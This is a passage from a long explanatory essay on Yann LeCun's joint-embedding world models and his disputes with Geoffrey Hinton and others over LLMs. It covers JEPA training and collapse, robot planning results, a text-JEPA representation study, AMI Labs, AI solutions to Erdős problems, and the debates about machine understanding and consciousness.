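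LeCun compares his alternative to the ideal gas law. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume because they ignore the position and speed of every molecule. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is supposed to find such a description by itself. It has an encoder *E*, which turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor *P*, which works only on representations. Given a frame *x* and a later frame *y*, training reduces the error

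‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*(*y*)‖²

The system never has to draw frame *y*. If the ripples are unpredictable, the encoder can reduce the error by leaving them out.

But the encoder can reduce the error even further by leaving everything out. If it gives the same list of numbers for every frame, the predictor is always right and the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs has gone into preventing it. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, adds a second term to the training objective that pushes the representations of different inputs towards a bell-shaped cloud spread equally in every direction, which a constant output can't form. Litman describes LeJEPA as an attempt to replace engineering tricks with a single principle.

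Training with LeJEPA's objective can still fail. In a later paper that applied it to captions, Balestriero and LeCun found that three of 36 runs with their usual setting collapsed partway through, as did every run in which they changed the weight of the objective's second term. Limiting the size of each training update prevented most of these failures.

### How a world model plans

To serve as a world model, the predictor must also take account of the robot's action *a* in each state *s*:

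*s*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Suppose a robot's gripper slides along a rail above a table. The gripper is at 0 cm, a cup is at 10 cm, and the goal is to move the cup to 30 cm. At each step the gripper can move 10 cm left or right, with its fingers open or closed. That makes four actions, so there are 4³ = 64 three-step plans.

The planner runs each plan through the world model and measures how far the cup ends up from the goal. If the gripper moves right three times with its fingers open, it passes over the cup, which stays at 10 cm, 20 cm short of the goal. If it moves right once with its fingers open, closes them around the cup and moves right twice more, the cup ends at 30 cm and the error is zero. The robot chooses the second plan without having tried either. A real arm can move in any direction by any amount, so its planner can't list every plan and has to search for a good one by adjusting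 the actions to lower the error.

LeCun has this kind of reasoning in mind when he objects to reasoning in tokens. AMI Labs describes its aim in the same terms. In a statement quoted by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the company says its systems will predict "how actions lead to consequences" so that they can plan.

LeCun's argument about compounding errors also applies to world models. Each predicted state is slightly wrong, and the next prediction starts from it, so a long plan drifts from what would really happen. The usual remedy is to carry out only the first action, look at the scene again, and make a new plan. For longer tasks, LeCun proposes a hierarchy in which higher levels leave out more detail and so can predict further ahead. But he told Manyika that deciding which level to use for a given problem "is a different story".

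### Results with robots and video

The most direct test of these ideas came while LeCun was still at Meta. In June 2025 its researchers released V-JEPA 2, which had learned from more than a million hours of internet video. They had also trained a predictor that takes actions into account, using less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a photograph of how the scene should look at the end, robot arms using this model could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. They succeeded in about 80% of attempts with a cup and 65% with a box.

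This is real planning with a learned world model, and it needed very little robot data. But the researchers gave the system photographs of the intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup, so it did not have to work out the smaller goals itself. Working out those goals was the main point of LeCun's example of the trip to Paris. Moving a cup is also much simpler than clearing a dinner table after one demonstration.

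LeJEPA's results concern images, not planning. After LeJEPA trained a large network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a simple classifier using the network's representations correctly categorised 79% of test images. This shows that the representations did not collapse and are useful for telling objects apart, but a network can recognise a cup without being able to predict what happens when someone pushes it.

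Researchers close to LeCun followed with two preprints in late May 2026. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), one gives a formal proof about what a JEPA learns, with guarantees that depend heavily on how the system is trained, and the other is a benchmark on which current world models proved brittle. The benchmark matters more for AMI Labs, because a planner can handle unfamiliar situations only as well as its world model predicts them.

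### A small text model against large LLMs

The paper that drew the most attention, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 29 October 2026), is about text. It compares a JEPA of 109 million parameters with LLMs of up to 72 billion. In the French press, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) presented the result as a small model forming a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger.

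The hypothesis in the title comes from Huh and colleagues, who observed in 2024 that models of text and models of images represent the world more similarly as they get larger. Balestriero and LeCun attribute this to the pairs of examples that a model learns to treat as alike. Two people's captions of the same photograph share the scene but not the wording, so an encoder that matches them has to represent the scene. Two damaged copies of one caption also share the wording, so the encoder wastes part of its representation on wording. Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction has a similar problem, because the beginning of a document and its continuation share an author and a style.

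They prove that, in an idealised world, encoders trained separately on text and images with the first kind of pair learn the same representation, except that one may be a rotated version of the other. The proof assumes a finite number of scenes and perfect training, and that every image or caption fully identifies its scene. None of their experiments meets these conditions exactly.

Their main experiment used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images alone, and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the text model. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten images.

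| Text model | Parameters | Average matches out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different descriptions of one image | 109 million | 1.84 |
| JEPA, damaged copies of one text | 109 million | 0.88 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.54 |
| Chance | | 0.10 |

The first three rows are the fairest comparison, because all three models were the same size and used the same texts. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun gave a next-token model two captions of the same photograph together, and its score hardly changed, so the JEPA's advantage came from how it used the pairs and not just from having them.

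They also report that next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples as the JEPA to reach about 1.1 matches. That figure may be too high, because they did not score the next-token model any earlier in its training, and it could have reached that score sooner.

The comparison with the large LLMs is weaker. The JEPA trained only on text, but most of it was descriptions that another AI system, given the images, had written for this purpose, whereas the LLMs trained on text of every kind. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced the descriptions in a smaller run with paraphrases written without the images, the score fell from 1.07 to 0.60. Another run, with a different setting, scored only 1.21, and the researchers chose the setting for the remaining runs after seeing that result. The average of all four runs, 1.68, is still above the score of every LLM they tested.

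In a second test, the researchers matched the text models to DINOv2 without using paired images and captions, then used that matching to classify photographs into 100 categories. The right category was among the JEPA's top five predictions 64% of the time, against 48% for Qwen3-8B, an LLM with 8 billion parameters. This makes it less likely that the JEPA's lead is an artifact of counting neighbours.

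These results bear on understanding only in a narrow sense, closer to Hinton's account than to LeCun's, and they don't measure whether a model can answer a question, reason or plan. If a word's meaning is a set of features, it matters whether a text model represents a dog on a beach and a puppy by the sea as similar, as a vision model does. The JEPA does this better than the LLMs. But Qwen2.5-72B, which learned from text alone, also scored more than 15 times chance, so its training had taught it something about how scenes look. Hinton would expect that, though LeCun can reply that the model needed an enormous amount of text to learn so little.

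The paper also does not address whether world models work. Balestriero and LeCun say their analysis does not cover JEPAs that predict the effect of an action, the kind AMI Labs needs for planning.

### What AMI Labs has released

AMI Labs had no product in early June 2026, when Tech Times put its team at about a dozen people. In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss its product plans. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, says AMI Labs has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even some suppliers and partners of world-model companies don't know exactly what those companies are working on.

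By December 2026, AMI Labs had therefore released mainly research. Both researchers behind the October paper list it as an affiliation, alongside their universities. They released the training code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and a demonstration that captions images, according to the Korean summary *플라토닉 표현 정리* (2026). V-JEPA 2 belongs to Meta, and LeJEPA came out before AMI Labs launched.

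LeCun's resignation is sometimes treated as an insider's verdict on LLMs, but it adds no evidence about them because his views were already public. He had proposed JEPA in 2022 and was saying by March 2024 that LLMs lacked essential parts of intelligence. The billion dollars shows only that investors think he might be right. Kambhampati agrees with LeCun that present systems are not a path to true intelligence, but told the New York Times that LeCun's newer methods are unproven.

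The move gives LeCun a financial interest in the claim that LLMs are a dead end, which is a reason to give more weight to his experiments than to his predictions. It also commits him to building the alternative, whereas at Meta he could say a better design was coming while other people built the LLMs. AMI Labs will have to produce a system that plans in places it has never seen, and people will be able to compare it with the LLMs available by then.

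## What each side kept and what it changed

LeCun made his most testable statements about LLMs on the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025, six months after o1 came out. He said LLMs were very good at retrieving known solutions but not at finding new solutions to problems someone had posed, and that they were worse still at asking good questions. He also forecast that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI, and that there was "absolutely no way" it would happen within two years, that is, by March 2027.

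### Retrieval and discovery

The podcast's host asked LeCun why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not used it to discover anything. LeCun replied that LLMs "in their purest form" cannot invent new things. He expected users to soon feel as if they had someone with a PhD sitting next to them, when they would really have a system with an enormous memory.

One example came in October 2025, when OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found solutions already in the literature, and LeCun was among the rivals who taunted OpenAI, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

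Seven months later OpenAI had a real result on the unit distance problem, which is to place *n* points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs. Erdős found a grid that does slightly better, and conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do much better than his. This means that the number of pairs can't exceed *n* raised to an exponent that approaches 1 as *n* grows. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI gave the conjecture to an internal LLM trained for general reasoning, and the model found arrangements with at least *n*¹⁺ᵋ pairs, where *ε* is a fixed number above zero. The number theorist Will Sawin then showed that *ε* can be at least 0.014.

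OpenAI announced the result on 20 May 2026, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes it as historically significant. Mathematicians checked the proof and published a companion paper. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) quotes one who would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, if a human had written it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself.

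A column for the Mathematical Association of America is closer to LeCun's view. It points out that the model worked with ideas mathematicians had already explored. The model's contribution was to proceed as if Erdős were wrong and keep applying known approaches until one produced a counterexample. But this is still the second of LeCun's three skills, because there was no existing answer for the model to retrieve. Most human proofs also combine known methods, and the column says that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

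Released models could also produce such results. A few weeks earlier, an amateur, Liam Price, had obtained a solution to another Erdős problem by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

LeCun's claim that LLMs do not find new solutions to new problems is therefore no longer true. His claim about asking good questions has held up better, since people posed every one of these problems. In a piece with Manyika in early 2026, he said that AI would remain a tool for a long time, with scientists directing it as a supervisor directs a doctoral student. The Erdős result is consistent with that.

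LeCun does not seem to have made any widely reported comment on the May result, so his view has to be inferred partly from an interview released five days before it, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). According to a machine-written summary, Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he said that LLMs excel at solving problems, especially in mathematics, where language is the medium of reasoning, but lack the creativity needed for work such as designing software. If the summary is accurate, in 14 months LeCun had gone from saying that LLMs can't solve problems to saying that they can.

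He had given Manyika two reasons not to be impressed by AI's results in mathematics. The first was that a program can check a proof, so a system can learn from its own attempts. The second was that some things are hard for people but not for computers. For example, Isaac Asimov's characters test a robot's intelligence by asking it for an integral, which ordinary software can now do. The first reason explains much of the progress. The second is weaker, because people gave software its methods for doing integrals, but nobody had a method for settling Erdős's conjecture.

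### Whether LLMs understand

LeCun debated Adam Brown, a physicist who works on Google's Gemini models, at Pioneer Works' *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds* in Brooklyn on 16 November 2025. Three days later, LeCun confirmed that he was leaving Meta. The video came out on 23 December as Pioneer Works' *Do LLMs Understand?* (2025), so people sometimes date the debate to December. When the moderator, Janna Levin, asked whether LLMs understand, Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of", according to TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*.

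LeCun's position on this question has hardly changed in three years, though this may sound like a concession. He said much the same in 2023, when he credited systems like GPT-4 with "a very superficial understanding of reality" in the conversation transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*. In March 2024 he told Fridman that LLMs understand language but not the physical world.

Brown argued from the models' results and from what researchers find inside them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's system did better than all but about a dozen of the human contestants, on problems that were not in its training data. When researchers trace how an LLM works on a mathematics question, they find circuits that compute the answer, although nobody programmed them. Brown compared this to evolution, in which a simple rule about leaving offspring produced eyes and brains. He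 saw no sign that progress was slowing, The Decoder reports.

According to TeamDay's account, LeCun accepted much of this. But he replied that such understanding is not grounded in physical reality, and he again compared the LLM's reading with the four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours. Brown answered that learning speed is not what matters. A cat learns to walk in a week and a human takes a year, but the cat isn't smarter. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other games, played far more games than any grandmaster and became better than all of them.

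Brown's answer works where a system can easily get a lot of practice. AlphaZero could play millions of games because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, and a model can attempt millions of mathematics problems because a program can mark the answers. A robot learning to stack a dishwasher has no perfect simulator, and it would break too many plates if it practiced millions of times on real ones. A method that needs a thousand times more practice than a child may therefore be impractical for household robots, even if it works for chess. So LeCun's point about efficiency is a good argument about robots, but not about whether LLMs understand mathematics.

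Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?* records LeCun's prediction that no LLM will ever manage to tidy up after dinner and put the dishes in the dishwasher. This is a concrete test, except that it's unclear what counts as an LLM. If a robot succeeded using an LLM that had also learned from video and controlled an arm, Brown could call this a success for LLMs, and LeCun could say that the machine isn't an LLM.

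### Did LeCun move the goalposts?

LeCun told Manyika that systems which generate many candidates and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs". If a system no longer counts as an LLM once it reasons well, then neither Brown's Olympiad result nor the unit distance result can be evidence against his view of LLMs, and nor can any other example of good reasoning.

LeCun has a defence. In his Harvard slides of March 2024, he criticised "Auto-Regressive" LLMs, which write one token after another, and listed "limited reasoning" among their faults, which is milder than saying that they cannot reason. He was also emphasising the physical world before the reasoning models appeared. That same month he cited Moravec's paradox to Fridman, in a passage that HackerNoon reproduces, saying that computers can easily play chess and solve integrals but can't do things that people hardly notice doing, such as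 picking up an object. He had already said in early 2024 that passing the bar exam proves little, so he isn't inventing an excuse when he says the same of an Olympiad medal.

But LeCun can't defend what he said in March 2025 by saying he meant only "pure" LLMs. The podcast's host asked specifically about models that reason step by step, and LeCun answered that chain of thought does not produce real reasoning and that a system able to solve new problems would need a new architecture with search at its core. The model that overturned Erdős's conjecture was, by OpenAI's account, an LLM trained for general reasoning. A single chain of thought doesn't fit LeCun's description of an impure LLM, because it needs no second network to choose among candidates.

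He does not use the qualification consistently. On a podcast in December 2025, he said the whole programme of training LLMs on synthetic data, correcting them after training and inventing "new tweaks on RL" (reinforcement learning) was "just never going to work" as a path to superintelligence (The Information Bottleneck's *Yann LeCun* (2025)). This claim covers reasoning models as well as pure LLMs. It is bolder and more useful than the qualified one, because it would be refuted if any of these methods did reach superintelligence.

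The charge is therefore fair when it concerns solving new problems, where LeCun made a claim, events contradicted it, and he now says something different. It is unfair when it concerns the physical world. In a July 2026 exchange with the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, LeCun based his case on robots and on continuous, noisy data, and he could have said the same in 2023. His case now depends more on these arguments because the argument from reasoning has weakened.

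His wording on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, has shifted in a similar way. In March 2025 he said that nobody had any idea how to build them, except by having them repeat plans they had seen in training. In a lecture in April 2026 he said that almost no existing agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this makes them dangerous (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)).

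LeCun has been cautious about how soon his approach could lead to human-level AI, but bolder about what will happen by 2027. In the April lecture he said that within five years, at the very best, people might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level AI, but would not have reached it. A month later, on Unsupervised Learning, he predicted that the industry would recognise the shift away from LLMs by early 2027. According to Video Highlight's summary, he also expected to show world models for robotics, industrial control and healthcare within 12 to 18 months, or between May and November 2027. He already had a company to promote when he gave these dates, but they are soon enough that his predictions can be checked.

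### Hinton on learning from contradictions

In March 2025 LeCun said he expected diminishing returns from LLMs because their developers had nearly run out of text. Hinton told StarTalk in February 2026 that it was "an open question" whether the gains from making models bigger and giving them more data were petering out. But he thought that models could get round the shortage by generating their own data.

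Hinton compares LLMs to programs that play Go. The early programs learned to imitate expert moves, so they could never become much better than the experts, and they ran out of expert games. Later ones played against themselves and could generate as many games as they needed. Hinton thinks an LLM that predicts the next word of a human document is still at the stage of imitating experts, but that reasoning gives it a way to get past that stage. If a model can reason from its beliefs to a conclusion it does not believe, it has found a mistake without reading anything new.

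Suppose that a model believes *A*, that whales are mammals, and also believes *A* → *B*, that if whales are mammals they breathe air. It nevertheless denies *B*, because it has absorbed a lot of text that treats whales as fish. All three attitudes can't be right. The same holds if the model is only more or less confident, because the rules of probability require that

P(*B*) ≥ P(*A*) + P(*A* → *B*) − 1

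If the model is 99% sure of *A* and 95% sure of *A* → *B*, it should be at least 94% sure of *B*, that whales breathe air. If it is only 30% sure of *B*, at least one of the three confidence levels must change to make them consistent, and training could raise the 30%.

As Hinton says, the inconsistency does not show whether the fault lies in the conclusion, the premises or the reasoning. The model could restore consistency by raising its confidence in *B* to 94%, but it could also do so by cutting its confidence that whales are mammals to 35%, which would be wrong. A sensible rule is to give up whichever belief has the least support, but that support comes from the training text, so a model trained on a medieval library would probably classify whales as fish.

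Hinton gave an example of an internally consistent mistake. In an interview published in December 2025, he said he had asked GPT-5 whether he had won a Nobel Prize (Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). GPT-5 answered that he had not. When he objected, it explained that he was a computer scientist, that there is no Nobel Prize for computer science, and that he must be thinking of the Turing Award. More reasoning of this kind would only have increased the model's confidence in its answer. GPT-5 corrected itself when it searched the web.

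The comparison with Go makes this difficulty easy to miss, because the rules of Go settle who has won every game. A proof checker can do the same in mathematics. If it accepts proofs of *A* and *A* → *B*, then *B* is true, and any model output that contradicts *B* has to be corrected. Tests do a similar job for code. There is no such check for most of what people argue about, such as why a firm failed or whether a treatment works. LeCun made the same distinction to Manyika, saying that a system can check programs and proofs but that more often a person has to rate the answers.

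In LeCun's account, a learner finds its mistakes by testing its predictions against the world. He told Manyika that at about eight months, infants in highchairs throw their toys on the floor again and again to watch them fall, and that a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't fall. This method can expose a set of beliefs that is consistent but false, which Hinton's model can't do on its own because it compares beliefs with each other rather than with the world.

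Still, noticing a contradiction is useful even when nothing can check which claim is wrong, because it shows where a model should look things up or think again. Hinton told StarTalk that he believed Gemini was already starting to learn in this way, though he gave no details. The mathematical results of 2026 support his argument for fields where answers can be checked, and Hinton seemed to agree. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that at a conference in New York in late May he was delighted by the Erdős result and said that in closed systems like mathematics an AI can make its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures. His extension of the argument to language in general, where he thinks models can get "hugely smarter without a lot more data", remains a conjecture.

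### Hinton's forecasts and the question of consciousness

GPT-5 disappointed Hinton, who told Zhao that it was better than GPT-4 but that he had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He still expected superintelligent AI sooner than he once had, because so much money and so many able people were going into the field. That added effort supports an earlier date only if it works.

In the same interview he warned against long forecasts, comparing looking ahead in AI to driving in fog. He said a year or two ahead was fairly clear, but five years was too far and ten much too far. A decade earlier he would have said that a machine able to answer any question like a mediocre expert was 30 years away. Five months after the interview, despite this warning, he predicted in New York that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and might rival Einstein within about 20 years.

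Hinton also told Zhao that he believes AI is already conscious, which goes further than saying that LLMs understand. In his example, a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm points to an object. Someone secretly puts a prism in front of the lens, and the chatbot points to one side of the object. When it learns about the prism, it says that it had the subjective experience of the object being off to one side. Hinton argues that the chatbot is using "subjective experience" as people do, to describe what would have to be true for its senses to be right.

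LeCun answered "absolutely not" when Levin asked whether LLMs are conscious, and even Brown said probably not. Hinton's prism example shows that a machine could use the words "subjective experience" correctly. It shows that the machine has subjective experience only if one accepts Hinton's view that a report of subjective experience is only a report of how one's senses have erred. His argument about understanding also depends on a definition that people can reject. According to Lichtenberg, Marcus, replying to Hinton's remarks in New York, said that researchers are creating "interactive fiction", not beings.

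### What they say about each other

When Zhao asked Hinton about LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, another researcher building world models, Hinton agreed that a system should be able to see and preferably to handle objects, because it would learn about space much faster that way. He also wanted to train models on YouTube videos, which contain far more information than their captions. But he thought a system could in principle learn how the world works from text alone, though inefficiently. He pointed out that an LLM that has read enough moves from a board game builds a model of the board without having seen one.

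This is close to what Hinton said in April 2024, and his position is closer to LeCun's than their reputations suggest. Both would give a machine video and a body. Hinton would add them to a chatbot, and when Zhao asked whether a combination of LLMs, world models and physical learning was the next step, he said "absolutely". LeCun would start with the world model. He said in March 2025 that he would keep the LLM as a component for turning thoughts into words, and compared the LLM to Broca's area, a small part of the brain involved in producing speech.

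LeCun has been less polite. His Unsupervised Learning interview of May 2026 has "Why Hinton is Wrong" in its title and includes a segment on why his views diverged from those of Hinton and Bengio. LeCun said there that Hinton had wanted to declare victory and retire, which is a remark about Hinton's motives and doesn't answer his arguments. Lichtenberg's report of Hinton's talk later that month includes no reply to the remark. Hinton had told Zhao in December that he had always planned to retire at 75, and that at 77 he was too old for research. LeCun is therefore right about the retirement, but his claim about declaring victory is harder to support, since Hinton also told Zhao that his mission in life had been to understand how the brain learns, and that he had "sort of failed at that".
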